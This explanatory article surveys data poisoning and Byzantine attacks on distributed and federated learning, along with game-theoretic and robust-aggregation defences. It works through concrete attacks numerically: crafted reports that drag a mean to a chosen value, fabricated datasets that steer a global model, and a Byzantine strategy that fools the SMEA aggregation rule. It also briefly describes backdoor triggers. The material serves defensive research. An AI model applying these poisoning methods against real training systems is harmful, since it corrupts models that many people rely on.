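# Data poisoning in distributed machine learning and the use of game theory to design secure training

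## How many machines train one model, and the game theory needed here

Distributed machine learning trains a single model on data stored across many machines. Hospitals can build a joint diagnostic classifier this way without handing over patient records, and a phone company can improve its keyboard without collecting what people type. Each machine, or node, keeps its own training examples and passes on results computed from them. The learner, the party that wants an accurate model, is spread over all the nodes and cannot inspect all the data in one place. An attacker can exploit this by corrupting the examples at a few nodes (data poisoning) or by taking over nodes so that they send arbitrary messages (Byzantine nodes). Either attack can damage the model that everyone uses.

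The attacker can tailor the corruption to the training procedure, which the learner can design with such attacks in mind. Game theory studies choices like these mathematically, where each side's result depends on what the other does. Researchers have used it to predict the damage from attacks and to design training that reduces it.

### Averaging through a server

In the more familiar arrangement a central server coordinates the nodes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, named it federated learning and had phones in mind. The server holds the current model, a list of parameters w. Client k (a node that works with a server) holds n_k of the n training examples, and F_k(w) is the model's average loss on them, where loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse. The aim is to make

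f(w) = Σ_k (n_k / n) F_k(w)

as small as possible, which is just the average loss over all examples, wherever they happen to lie.

Training runs in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them w. In the simplest version, FedSGD, each of them computes the gradient g_k of its own loss, meaning the direction in parameter space in which that loss rises fastest, and sends it back. With every client taking part, the server then steps the other way:

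w ← w − s Σ_k (n_k / n) g_k

where s is the step size. A client with 600 of 1,000 examples has six times the pull of a client with 100. In the better-known version, FederatedAveraging, each client takes many such steps on its own data before replying, and the server averages the resulting models with the same weights. Phones have slow uplinks and fast processors, so it pays to trade messages for local work; McMahan and colleagues cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 against ordinary synchronised training.

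They also listed clients that "send corrupted updates" among the practical problems they left aside. That omission matters because the method averages the clients' updates. Suppose five clients with equal weight each report one number, and the honest reports are 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3. The mean and median are both 2.1. If an attacker takes over the fifth client and reports 102.3, the mean jumps to 22.1. The attacker can also set the mean to any chosen value T. The four honest reports sum to 8.2, so the fifth client needs to report 5T − 8.2. For a mean of −50, it reports −258.2.

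The median is the middle report after sorting, so it lies between 2.0 and 2.1 whatever the fifth client sends. If two of the five clients are corrupted, the median stays within the range of the three honest reports, but if three are corrupted, the attacker can set it to any value.

This protection can distort the result even when nobody attacks. Suppose five honest clients with different data report 0, 0, 0, 5 and 5. The objective f requires their mean, 2, but the median is 0, the same as it would be without the last two clients. Such differences are normal on phones, since each phone's data reflect one person's habits. A server that sees only the reports cannot tell an unusual user from a corrupted one.

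### The linear support vector machine

Much of the game-theoretic work on distributed training concerns a rather simple model, the support vector machine (SVM). *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) extended SVMs to data that no boundary can separate without errors. A linear SVM sorts inputs into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. It computes a score w·x + b from the input x, using a weight vector w and an offset b, and predicts the sign of the score. In two dimensions, the points with score zero form a line, and training means choosing that line.

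Usually many lines separate the two classes. The SVM chooses the line with the widest empty band around it, and the width of that band is the margin. Stanford NLP's *Support vector machines* works through an example with (1, 1) in class −1 and (2, 3) in class +1. The widest band lies at right angles to the segment between them, which gives w = (0.4, 0.8) and b = −2.2, so the two points score −1 and +1. In general, once w and b are scaled so that the closest points score ±1, the margin equals 2/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, so a wider margin means a shorter w. In this example the margin is √5, the distance between the two points. Adding another class −1 point at (2, 0) doesn't change the line, because its score of −1.4 puts it outside the band. The line depends only on the points on the edge of the band, which are called support vectors.

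Real data rarely separate this neatly, so the SVM allows violations and charges for them. The charge for an example x with label y is the hinge loss,

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)),

which is zero for an example on the correct side and outside the band, and grows in proportion as the example moves into the band and across the line. Training minimises

½‖w‖² + C × (sum of the hinge losses).

The constant C sets the trade-off between a wide margin and few violations. Suppose a stray class +1 point lies at (1.5, 1.5), very close to the class −1 points. We can either keep the old line and accept the penalty for the stray point, or use a new line, w = (2, 2) and b = −5, which fits in the narrow gap between the stray point and the class −1 points.

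| Point and label | Score, old line | Hinge loss, old line | Score, new line | Hinge loss, new line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (2, 0), −1 | −1.4 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (2, 3), +1 | +1 | 0 | +5 | 0 |
| (1.5, 1.5), +1 | −0.4 | 1.4 | +1 | 0 |
| Margin | 2.24 | | 0.71 | |
| ½‖w‖² | 0.4 | | 4 | |

The training objective is 0.4 + 1.4C for the old line and 4 for the new one, so they tie at C ≈ 2.6 (around there a line in between beats both). At C = 1 the old line is better, with 1.8 against 4, and at C = 10 it is worse, with 14.4 against 4. Stanford NLP describes this general pattern, in which a classifier with a large C bends to fit individual points and one with a small C follows the bulk of the data. An attacker could exploit this, since one well-placed point moved the boundary from x₁ + 2x₂ = 5.5 to x₁ + x₂ = 2.5. Whether the point could do so depended on C, which the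 learner had picked beforehand.

### Training with neighbours only

A server is convenient, but it is a single point of failure. Forero, Cano and Giannakis (2010) did without one in *Consensus-Based Distributed Support Vector Machines*. Their network has V nodes, and each node exchanges messages only with the nodes it is directly linked to. The network can have any shape as long as it is connected, meaning that a path of links leads from any node to any other.

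The construction starts from the ordinary SVM on the pooled data and gives each node v its own copy of the classifier, w_v and b_v. The nodes jointly minimise

½ Σ_v ‖w_v‖² + V·C_l Σ_v Σ_n max(0, 1 − y_vn(w_v·x_vn + b_v))

subject to w_v = w_u and b_v = b_u for every pair of neighbours v and u. Here x_vn and y_vn are the n-th example at node v and its label, and C_l is the learner's version of the constant C. (The notation is that of Zhang and Zhu (2020), in *Security of Distributed Machine Learning*, who use this algorithm to study attacks.) The equalities are the consensus constraints. Agreement between neighbours spreads along paths, so in a connected network all V copies must coincide. The first sum then counts the same ‖w‖² V times over, and the factor V in front of C_l keeps the balance right: the whole expression is V times the objective of the central SVM. Forero and colleagues prove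 the two problems equivalent. A distributed support vector machine (DSVM) of this kind aims at exactly the classifier that one computer would find with all the data in front of it.

Forero and colleagues solve the problem without pooling the data by using the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which dates from the 1970s. *Distributed Optimization and Statistical Learning via the Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers* (Boyd, Parikh and colleagues, 2011) reviews the method at length. ADMM splits a large problem into small local ones and coordinates their solutions by penalizing disagreement. The vector r_v stacks w_v and b_v to represent node v's whole classifier. The node's multiplier, α_v, is a vector of the same length that holds the current penalty weights and starts at zero. One round works as follows.

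1. Node v solves a small SVM problem of its own. It picks the r_v that minimises ½‖w_v‖² + V·C_l × (its own hinge losses) + 2α_v·r_v + η Σ_u ‖r_v − m_vu‖², where the last sum runs over its neighbours u, and m_vu is the midpoint between the classifiers that v and u held after the previous round.
2. Node v sends the new r_v to its neighbours and receives theirs.
3. Node v updates its multiplier: α_v ← α_v + (η/2) Σ_u (r_v − r_u).

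The tuning constant η > 0 sets how strongly the midpoints attract. The multiplier adds up past disagreement. If node v's value in some coordinate stays above its neighbours' values, the multiplier for that coordinate grows until v's value comes down. Boyd and colleagues interpret the multiplier as the price of having disagreed with the consensus.

In practice node v carries out step 1 through the dual of its problem, a quadratic program with one unknown λ_vn per local example, each between 0 and V·C_l. The classifier then follows from

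r_v = U_v⁻¹ (X_vᵀ Y_v λ_v − f_v),

where X_v stacks the node's examples with a column of ones for the offset, and Y_v carries the labels on its diagonal. The vector f_v = 2α_v − η Σ_u (r_v + r_u) collects what the node knows from prices and neighbours, with r_v and r_u taken from the previous round. U_v is a fixed diagonal matrix that depends on η and on the number of neighbours. The formula keeps the two influences on a node apart: its own data enter through λ_v, and the rest of the network enters only through f_v.

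A case small enough for pencil and paper has three nodes in a chain, A–B–C, with one example each, a single input feature and no offset, so that the whole classifier is one number w. Node A holds x = 1 with label +1, node B holds x = −0.5 with label −1, and node C holds x = 0.2 with label +1. Set C_l = 1 and η = ½, and start everything at zero. In the first round B minimises

½w² + 3·max(0, 1 − 0.5w) + ½(w² + w²).

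The 3 is V·C_l, and the last bracket pulls B towards its two neighbours, which are both still at zero. The slope of this expression is 3w − 1.5, which is zero at w = 0.5, so B takes that value. The same calculation gives 1 at A and 0.3 at C. The nodes then exchange these values and set their multipliers. B is 0.5 below A and 0.2 above C, so its multiplier becomes ¼ × (−0.5 + 0.2) = −0.075.

| | Node A | Node B | Node C |
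|---|---|---|---|
| w after round 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Multiplier after round 1 | 0.125 | −0.075 | −0.05 |
| w after round 2 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| w after round 3 | 1 | 1.07 | 0.82 |

A negative multiplier favors a larger w, so B and C both increase their w in round 2. B overshoots slightly in round 3, but all three settle at w = 1 over further rounds. A central SVM trained on all three examples also gives w = 1.

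In the first round, B sent C the number 0.5 and C sent B the number 0.3. The examples and multipliers stayed on their own nodes. With p input features, each node's message is p + 1 numbers per round, however many examples the node holds. The parameters must carry information about the data for training to work, so keeping the data local does not guarantee that they stay secret. McMahan and colleagues show that, in the server setting, the gradient of a simple word-count model can reveal exactly which words a user typed. A bigger problem for security is that B cannot tell why C sent 0.3, because an honest node with uninformative data and a node with tampered data look the same to a neighboring node.

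Forero and colleagues tested the method on networks whose nodes clearly depend on their neighbours. In one test, 30 nodes held 10 examples each, drawn from two overlapping Gaussian clouds; even the best possible classifier gets 11.03% of such points wrong. Averaged over 500 runs, the DSVM quickly became more accurate than classifiers that the nodes had trained alone, and its accuracy approached that of the central SVM. A harder test used handwritten 2s and 9s, spread over 25 nodes with 472 images each. Every node had images of only one digit, so none could train a two-class classifier by itself. After a moderate number of rounds, the average error was still close to that of the central classifier, even with the nodes arranged in a ring. The constant η had to be chosen with some care, because a very high value made the nodes' classifiers agree before they had learned to classify.

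The method also tolerates node failures. If a node stops communicating, the others converge to the classifier for the remaining data, unless the loss splits the network, in which case each part converges separately. The method does not protect against a node that stays online and follows the procedure on corrupted examples. The equivalence with the central SVM holds for any data the nodes contain, so all the nodes will converge to the classifier that fits the pooled data, including the corrupted examples.

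### A game over which node to corrupt

Suppose an attacker chooses one of two nodes to corrupt and a defender chooses one to inspect. One node is a hub with many neighbours, and the other is a leaf with one. In this invented example, corrupting the hub adds 6 percentage points to the model's error and corrupting the leaf adds 2, unless the defender inspects the corrupted node and repairs it, which prevents any increase. The attacker and defender are the *players*, and the table gives the attacker's *payoff* for each pair of choices.

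| | Defender inspects hub | Defender inspects leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker corrupts hub | 0 | 6 |
| Attacker corrupts leaf | 2 | 0 |

The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, so their payoffs add up to zero and the game is *zero-sum*. It would not be zero-sum if, say, the attacker also had to pay for the break-in and that expense did not affect the defender's payoff.

A *best reply* is the choice that serves a player best given what the other does. If the defender inspects the hub, the attacker's best reply is to corrupt the leaf. The defender's best reply is then to inspect the leaf, which makes the attacker switch to the hub, and the defender return to inspecting the hub. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices that are best replies to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. This table has no Nash equilibrium if each player must choose a single node.

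The game does have an equilibrium if both players may randomise. A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each option. If the defender inspects the hub with probability ¾, corrupting the hub yields ¼ × 6 = 1.5 on average and corrupting the leaf yields ¾ × 2 = 1.5, so the attacker cannot do better than 1.5. If the attacker corrupts the hub with probability ¼, the defender loses 1.5 on average whichever node is inspected. These two mixed strategies are the equilibrium, and 1.5 is the value of the game. The attacker mostly corrupts the leaf, even though that does less damage. The hub is the better target, so the defender guards it more. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with finitely many options has an equilibrium of this sort.

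An equilibrium of a zero-sum game is also called a *saddle point*. The payoff there is the highest the attacker can reach against the defender's strategy and the lowest the defender can force against the attacker's. Players do not always need to randomise. Suppose inspection only halves the damage, so the top row of the table becomes 3 and 6, and the bottom row 2 and 1. Corrupting the hub is now better for the attacker in both columns, and the defender's best reply is to inspect it. The 3 in the top left is therefore a saddle point at which neither player randomises.

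The options need not come from a short list either. In the game of Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Design Secure and Resilient Distributed Support Vector Machines*, the attacker chooses how far to shift each training example at the captured nodes and the learner chooses the classifiers, so both have a continuum to pick from. If K(w, δ) is what the learner pays when it plays w and the attacker plays δ, a saddle point is a pair (w₀, δ₀) with

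K(w₀, δ) ≤ K(w₀, δ₀) ≤ K(w, δ₀) for every permitted w and δ.

The left inequality means that the attacker cannot gain by moving away from δ₀, and the right one means that the learner cannot gain by moving away from w₀. When the players have a continuum of options, von Neumann's theorem no longer establishes whether such a pair exists. Its existence depends on the shape of K.

So far, each player has chosen without seeing the other's choice. In a *Stackelberg game*, one player, the leader, commits first, and the follower sees that commitment before choosing. Suppose the defender in the first table leads with a fixed plan. If it announces "hub", the attacker targets the leaf and the damage is 2. If it announces "leaf", the attacker targets the hub and the damage is 6. The best fixed plan therefore loses 2, compared with 1.5 in the equilibrium. If the attacker has to lead with a fixed plan,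 the defender inspects the announced node and the damage is 0. Going first does not hurt a leader in this game who can commit to probabilities and keep the actual draw secret. The defender can announce "hub with probability ¾" and still lose only 1.5. Which order fits a real system is an empirical question. Zhang and Zhu point out that learning algorithms are often open-source tools, so an attacker can easily obtain their details. To that extent the learner has moved first, even if unintentionally.

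## Corrupted data at a node and false messages from a node

In data poisoning, the attacker prepares a corrupted dataset before training starts, and the node then follows the training procedure correctly. If a server averages gradients, the poisoned client sends it the true gradient of the loss on that dataset in every round. In a DSVM, the node sends the classifier that solves its local problem on the corrupted examples. A Byzantine node's messages need not be computed from any dataset. The node can choose each message after reading what the honest nodes have sent, and it can coordinate with other captured nodes. The name "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors.

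A Byzantine node can send any message that a poisoned node can, as well as messages that no poisoned data could produce. In the averaging example, the fifth client dragged the mean to −50 by reporting −258.2. A Byzantine client can send that number directly, but a poisoned client needs examples whose gradient is −258.2 at the model the server just sent, and often no such examples exist. With the hinge loss, for instance, the gradient on one example is either zero or −y times the input x. If the inputs are pixel values between 0 and 1, every coordinate of the client's average gradient for w lies between −1 and 1, however the attacker changes the images.

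### Forms of poisoning

Label flipping swaps the labels +1 and −1 without changing the inputs, as when someone marks spam as legitimate mail. An attacker can instead keep the label and alter the features, for example by deleting telltale words from the spam in the training set. Zhang and Zhu study a data attack of this kind, which replaces an input x with x − δ. Injection adds new examples and requires no access to the existing ones, so anyone who can open an account or post a review can try it.

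In clean-label poisoning, the attacker selects examples or makes small changes to them but keeps every label correct, so checking the labels does not reveal the attack. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker plants examples that pair a trigger, such as an odd phrase, with a label of the attacker's choice. The trained model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger, so an ordinary accuracy test does not detect the backdoor. These categories overlap; for instance, a backdoor attack can use correct labels. Most of the theory below concerns untargeted attacks, which are meant to make the model worse overall, and little of it covers backdoors.

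The ordinary support vector machine (SVM), trained with all the data on one computer, was an early target of data poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) injected a mislabelled point and repeatedly moved it in the direction that most increased the error on held-out data. They could compute that direction because the SVM's solution changes smoothly when one training point moves slightly, as long as the set of support vectors stays the same. In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) studied which labels an attacker should flip when it can change only a limited number. Zhang and Zhu later applied this kind of attack to distributed SVMs (DSVMs).

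### Attacks on the network

Zhang and Zhu consider three network attacks in addition to these attacks on data. In *node capture*, the attacker takes over the software and hardware of an existing node. The attacker can then poison the node's data, falsify its messages or change its training problem. For example, if the attacker sets the constant C_l to zero, the hinge losses no longer count and the best classifier is w = 0, which ignores the input.

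In a *Sybil attack*, the attacker adds nodes that pose as ordinary participants. Random numbers from such a node would be easy to spot, so in Zhang and Zhu's experiments the node sends its neighbour a slightly perturbed copy of the neighbour's own classifier. In a *man-in-the-middle attack*, the attacker intercepts messages between two honest nodes and gives each a perturbed version of what the other sent, so each in effect has a Byzantine neighbour.

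Nearly every guarantee for distributed training assumes that the attacker controls a minority of the nodes. An attacker who can easily create fake nodes, known as Sybil nodes, can break that assumption, whether those nodes send false messages or hold poisoned data. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, cite Facebook's report that it removed around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019.

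Zhang and Zhu also consider attacks on a node's inputs or classifier after training. They regard these attacks as weak in a distributed system because the other nodes still predict correctly and the compromised nodes can be identified by their higher risk.

### When poisoned data can do the work of false gradients

Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an attacker limited to poisoning data can do the same harm as a Byzantine attacker. The result matters even for machines that trusted organisations run, where some engineers regard the Byzantine model as too pessimistic and poisoning as the realistic threat.

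Their setting is personalised federated learning. Each user n keeps a personal model θ_n, the server keeps a global model ρ, and training minimises

Σ_n L_n(θ_n) + λ Σ_n ‖ρ − θ_n‖²

where L_n is the loss on user n's own data. The second sum, weighted by λ, pulls the personal models and the global model together. In each round a user sends the gradient of its own pull, 2λ(ρ − θ_n), and the server adds up these gradients and takes a step.

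Suppose an attacker has found a sequence of false gradients that converges to a limit g and drives the global model to a target t. To get the same result with corrupted data, the attacker first computes the personal model for which an honest node would send the gradient g at t, which is θ = t − g/(2λ). The attacker then uses θ to label many examples and gives them to the node as training data. The node trains correctly, learns approximately θ, and so sends gradients that approach g.

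The numbers from the averaging example also work here. Suppose λ = ½ and four honest users have so much data that their personal models stay at 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. The global model then settles at the mean of all five personal models. To move it to −50, the attacker needs a personal model of −258.2, and gets it by using a large dataset in which every example satisfies y = −258.2x.

The theorem requires convex losses and a constant learning rate. It also requires the gradient attack to converge, so it doesn't cover an attacker who keeps changing tactics. Finally, the learning method must let any user who supplies enough data recover the model behind those data, whatever the other users supply. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this local PAC* learning (PAC is short for "probably approximately correct") and prove it for linear and logistic regression. They define each user's loss as a sum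 over examples, so the more data a user has, the more strongly those data determine the user's personal model. Deep networks generally lack this property because swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the predictions, which leaves no single set of parameters to recover. For these networks, the theory applies at most to the last layer, with the earlier layers frozen.

The attacker must also be able to fabricate data freely. For linear regression, a single poisoned example is enough, but its input must grow in proportion to the number of users and its label with the square of that number, so a basic outlier check would catch it. Spreading the attack over many ordinary-looking inputs avoids this but requires a much larger dataset. In a test on handwritten digits, the attacker aimed for a model that reads 0 as 1, 1 as 2 and so on, and 2,000 fabricated images were effective against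 60,000 honest ones. Replacing the squared distance ‖ρ − θ_n‖² with the plain distance, which limits every user's gradient to length λ, worked as a defence against the corresponding gradient attack.

Because of the equivalence, known limits on defence against false gradients also apply to data poisoning. If F of N users supply poisoned data, no algorithm can guarantee that the distance between the global model and the average of the honest users' models will be less than F/(N − F) times the largest distance between any two honest users' models. With 10 poisoned users out of 30, the limit is half that largest distance.

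Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) object in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* that the equivalence concerns only non-robust training, in which the server adds up the gradients it receives. Both attacks defeat such a server, but that doesn't show whether they are equally strong against a server with a robust aggregation rule.

### The same limit on training error

*On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) compares the two threats when the server defends itself. From here on, n is the number of clients and f is the number the attacker controls, with f less than n/2.

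The five clients that reported 0, 0, 0, 5 and 5 illustrate their main argument. Suppose the attacker may have poisoned any two of them. If the 5s are poisoned, the honest clients' average is 0. If two of the 0s are poisoned, the honest reports are 0, 5 and 5, which average 3.33. The server receives the same five numbers either way, so any answer it gives will be wrong by at least 1.67 in one of the two cases. To cause this error, the poisoned clients need only data that an honest client might have had.

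In the general version, ζ² bounds the heterogeneity of the honest clients, measured as the average squared distance between their gradients and the mean of those gradients. A second constant, μ, describes how quickly the loss rises away from its minimum. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that under poisoning no method based on gradients can guarantee to bring the honest clients' loss closer to its minimum than a constant times

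(f/n) · ζ²/μ.

They then prove that a known defence achieves this order of error even when the f clients are Byzantine. Each client sends a running average of its recent gradients, and the server takes a trimmed mean, which drops the f largest and f smallest values in every coordinate before averaging. The number of training rounds also matches, at least for losses that curve about equally in all directions. A learner who fears only poisoning therefore gives up at most a constant factor in guaranteed error by using a defence against arbitrary messages.

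The attacker could also corrupt b of the m examples at every client instead of taking over whole clients. The unavoidable error is then of order (b/m) · σ²/μ, where σ² bounds the variance of the gradients within a client's data. For the same share of corrupted examples, taking over whole clients does more damage if clients differ from one another more than the examples within a client do, as is common in federated learning.

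### How much one honest example can matter

A low training loss is only useful if it carries over to new data, and Boudou and colleagues find that the two threats differ in this respect. Farhadkhani and colleagues let the honest clients draw fresh examples in every round. Boudou and colleagues instead give each client a fixed dataset of m examples, as in most real training, and ask how far the loss on new data can exceed the loss on those examples.

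The analysis uses *uniform stability*. A training procedure is ε-uniformly stable if, for any dataset, changing a single honest example changes the expected loss on any test example by at most ε. A model that depends little on any one example can't have memorised much, and the average gap between training loss and loss on new data is then at most ε.

They also need a measure of how well a server resists bad updates. Let F be the aggregation rule, which turns n updates into one. It is *(f, κ)-robust* if, for any n updates and any group S of n − f of them,

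‖F − (mean of S)‖² ≤ κ × (variance of S in the direction in which it varies most).

The condition covers every group of that size because the server doesn't know which one is honest. A small κ means the result stays close to the honest mean relative to how much the honest updates differ. However, κ can't be arbitrarily small. If the reports are 0, 0, 0, 5 and 5 and f = 2, a robust rule must return 0 because the three 0s have no variance. The condition also covers the group 0, 5, 5, which has mean 3.33 and variance 5.56. The squared distance from 0 to that mean is 11.1, so κ must be at least 2. The general limit is κ ≥ f/(n − 2f). Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, prove the same limit for a version of the definition that uses the total variance of S. They also show that some published values of κ thought to be tight were not the best possible.

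Boudou and colleagues concentrate on smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA), a rule whose κ is of the best possible order when f stays clearly below n/2. The server compares every group of n − f updates and averages the group with the smallest variance in its widest direction. With a single parameter, this is the group with the smallest variance. Trying every group takes a lot of computation, since there are about 30 million ways to choose 20 clients out of 30.

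Suppose that the loss is convex and smooth and that its gradients have length at most G. After T rounds with step size γ, the change that one honest example can cause under poisoning is at most

2γG²T × ( f/(n − f) + 1/((n − f)m) ).

The first term is due to the attack and does not depend on m. The second term is what the honest clients would face if they trained alone, and it shrinks as they collect more data. With 10 poisoned clients and 20 honest clients that hold 1,000 examples each, the first term is 0.5 and the second is 0.00005. The bound is tight up to constants for SMEA, and the upper limit applies to any rule that averages n − f of the gradients.

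Boudou and colleagues prove that, for Byzantine nodes, the attack term is at least of order √(f/(n − 2f)) when f is n/3 or more. The following values are for 30 clients and leave out constants.

| Clients under attack | Attack term, poisoning | Attack term, Byzantine nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.11 | unknown, from 0.11 to 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 14 | 0.88 | 2.65 |

The Byzantine lower bound comes from a very simple model with one parameter θ, where the loss on an example z is zθ and z lies between −1 and 1. The gradient on an example is then z itself, wherever θ happens to be. With n = 30 and f = 10, the attack works like this:

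1. Of the 20 honest clients, 10 hold only examples with z = 1 and 10 hold only examples with z = −1. Their gradients have mean 0 and variance 1.
2. The 10 Byzantine nodes all send 2. Together with the ten honest 1s they form a group of 20 with a variance of only 0.25, so SMEA selects this group and ignores every honest client at −1. The group's mean is 1.5, and θ moves by 1.5γ per round in the negative direction.
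3. Now change one honest example from 1 to 0 and train again. The Byzantine nodes read all the messages, notice the difference and switch to an enormous number. SMEA discards them and averages the 20 honest clients, whose gradients nearly cancel, so θ hardly moves.

A single example leaves the two runs about 1.5γT apart after T rounds. The construction requires f ≥ n/3 because the Byzantine nodes have to take the places of half of the honest nodes.

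A poisoned node can't carry out step 2 or step 3. It can't send 2 because its gradient is an average of numbers between −1 and 1, and it can't react to a changed honest example because the attacker chose its data before training began. The attacker can still exploit near-ties between groups of clients. Suppose three clients have gradients 0, −1 and just under 1, and one of the last two is poisoned. SMEA averages the closest pair, which is 0 and the value just under 1. If one example at the first client changes from 0 to −1, that client's gradient falls slightly and becomes closer to −1, so SMEA averages those two instead and θ moves in the opposite direction. In larger groups, one changed example can swap up to f of the n − f selected clients, but each of them still sends a gradient of normal size, which gives the ratio f/(n − f).

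This also explains why the two threats looked alike on training error. Training error depends on how far an attack can push the estimated direction of descent away from the right one, and in the worst case ordinary-looking data can push it as far as arbitrary messages can. Stability instead depends on how the attack changes when one honest example changes, and a Byzantine node can make that change arbitrarily abrupt.

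Stability only sets an upper limit on the generalisation error (the gap between training loss and loss on new data), so a difference in stability between Byzantine and poisoning attacks need not produce a difference in generalisation error. Boudou and colleagues show that it can, using a data distribution for which the generalisation error is exactly proportional to the instability. For this distribution, some Byzantine attack causes a larger generalisation error than any poisoning attack, by a factor of order (n − f)/√(f(n − 2f)). This expression equals 2 at f = n/3 and exceeds √n/2 as f approaches n/2.

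Numerical experiments on the construction used 15 clients with one example each, five passes, and between one and seven clients under attack. The error under poisoning closely followed the theoretical bound, including its constants. The tailored Byzantine attack did considerably more damage for every number of attackers, even when fewer than a third of the clients were attacked. These experiments test the theory's worst case on data built for that purpose, so they are weak evidence about the size of the gap between the two attacks on real tasks.

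When fewer than a third of the nodes are Byzantine, the theory has an upper bound of order √(f/(n − f)) but no matching lower bound. Nobody knows whether the gap in this range grows with the number of clients or is a constant factor. The question matters because an attacker who holds a tenth of the nodes is a more common concern than one who holds 40 percent. The theorems also assume a smooth loss, so they do not directly cover a DSVM, whose hinge loss has a kink.

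If the gap holds in practice, it is worth the effort to limit Byzantine nodes to poisoning their data. Boudou and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets a node prove its updates were computed from a dataset it committed to in advance, without revealing the data. The server would still need a robust aggregation rule, because a node can give a valid proof for an update computed from corrupted data.

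### What a few corrupted parties can always achieve

No aggregation rule removes the threat of poisoning completely. In *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering*, Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2018) consider m parties who take turns sharing training examples, from which a fixed rule computes a model. In a *(k, p)-poisoning* attack, the attacker controls k of the m parties, to a degree set by p. Each example from a corrupted party must come from a distribution within statistical distance p of the honest one, so roughly a share 1 − p of that party's examples is still genuine. When p = 1, the attacker has full control of those parties.

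Pick any bad property of the final model, such as a risk above 10 percent or a wrong answer on one particular email, and let μ be the probability that honest training produces it. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019), in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, prove that some attacker can raise this probability to

μ^(1 − p·k/m).

If an attacker fully controls 10 of 30 parties, the exponent is ⅔, and the chance of a bad model rises from 10 percent to 21.5 percent. If the attacker can tamper with just half of each corrupted party's data, the chance rises to only 14.7 percent.

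When a corrupted party's turn comes, the attacker draws an example from the honest distribution and simulates the rest of training. If the simulated model has the bad property, the attacker submits the example. Otherwise it draws another. An honest party could have produced any of the submitted examples, and their labels are correct if the original data contain no wrong labels, so inspecting examples individually doesn't help. A better aggregation rule doesn't help either, because the attacker can include whatever rule the learner uses in the simulation.

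To do this, the attacker must see the examples shared so far, be able to sample from the other parties' distributions, and know the rule, which must not make random choices hidden from the attacker. The attacker also chooses its examples during training. The theorem does not guarantee the same success for a less flexible poisoner who must fix the whole dataset in advance.

The guaranteed damage depends on μ, the probability that honest training produces the bad property. If μ is zero, the theorem guarantees no damage. If μ is one in a million, full control of a third of the parties raises the probability to one in 10,000, a hundredfold increase that many learners could tolerate. The theorem matters most where honest training is already unreliable, for instance on an unusual input that the model gets wrong in one run out of ten.

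## How much poisoned nodes damage a model trained through a server

Published measurements of the damage range from almost nothing to total failure. In *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 100 clients, 20 of which sent false updates. With plain averaging, its accuracy (the share of test images classified correctly) fell from 94.5 percent to 10 percent, no better than guessing among ten digits. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a digit classifier with ten clients and flipped every label at one of them. When all ten held similar data, plain averaging reached 94.2 percent accuracy, compared with 94.4 percent without the attack.

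These experiments differ in the share of clients attacked, but they differ more in what the attacker could do. Lee and colleagues' malicious clients could send the server anything, while Peng and colleagues' poisoned client computed its updates correctly from wrong labels. Most robust aggregation rules are designed for clients that can send anything. Researchers disagree about whether these rules also help against wrong labels, and in some conditions the rules make the model worse.

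### Four robust rules on one example

Suppose seven clients each report one number and the server allows for up to two bad reports, so n = 7 and f = 2. The five honest clients report 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9. The ideal result is their mean, 4.2.

The *median* is the fourth of the seven reports in order of size, and the *trimmed mean* is the average of the middle three. Both rules treat each parameter of a real update separately, so the median is usually called the coordinate-wise median.

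*Krum* compares whole updates instead. It scores each update by summing its squared distances to the n − f − 1 other updates nearest to it, then returns the update with the lowest score. This relies on honest updates being in the majority and lying close to one another. *MultiKrum* computes the same scores but averages the m lowest-scoring updates. Here m = n − f = 5.

| Rule | Bad reports are −60 and −50 | Bad reports are −1 and 0 |
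|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −12.7 | 2.86 |
| Median | 2 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Krum | 4 | 1 |
| MultiKrum | 4.2 | 1.2 |

When the poisoned nodes report −60 and −50, the plain mean is useless. Krum returns 4, whose score is the sum of its squared distances to its nearest neighbours, 5, 2, 1 and 9, which is 1 + 4 + 9 + 25 = 39. MultiKrum keeps exactly the five honest reports.

An honest client might send −1 or 0. These two values cluster with the low honest ones, so Krum returns 1, and MultiKrum averages −1, 0, 1, 2 and 4 and discards the honest 5 and 9. The plain mean now comes closest to the honest mean of 4.2.

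### Guarantees for MultiKrum and for large models

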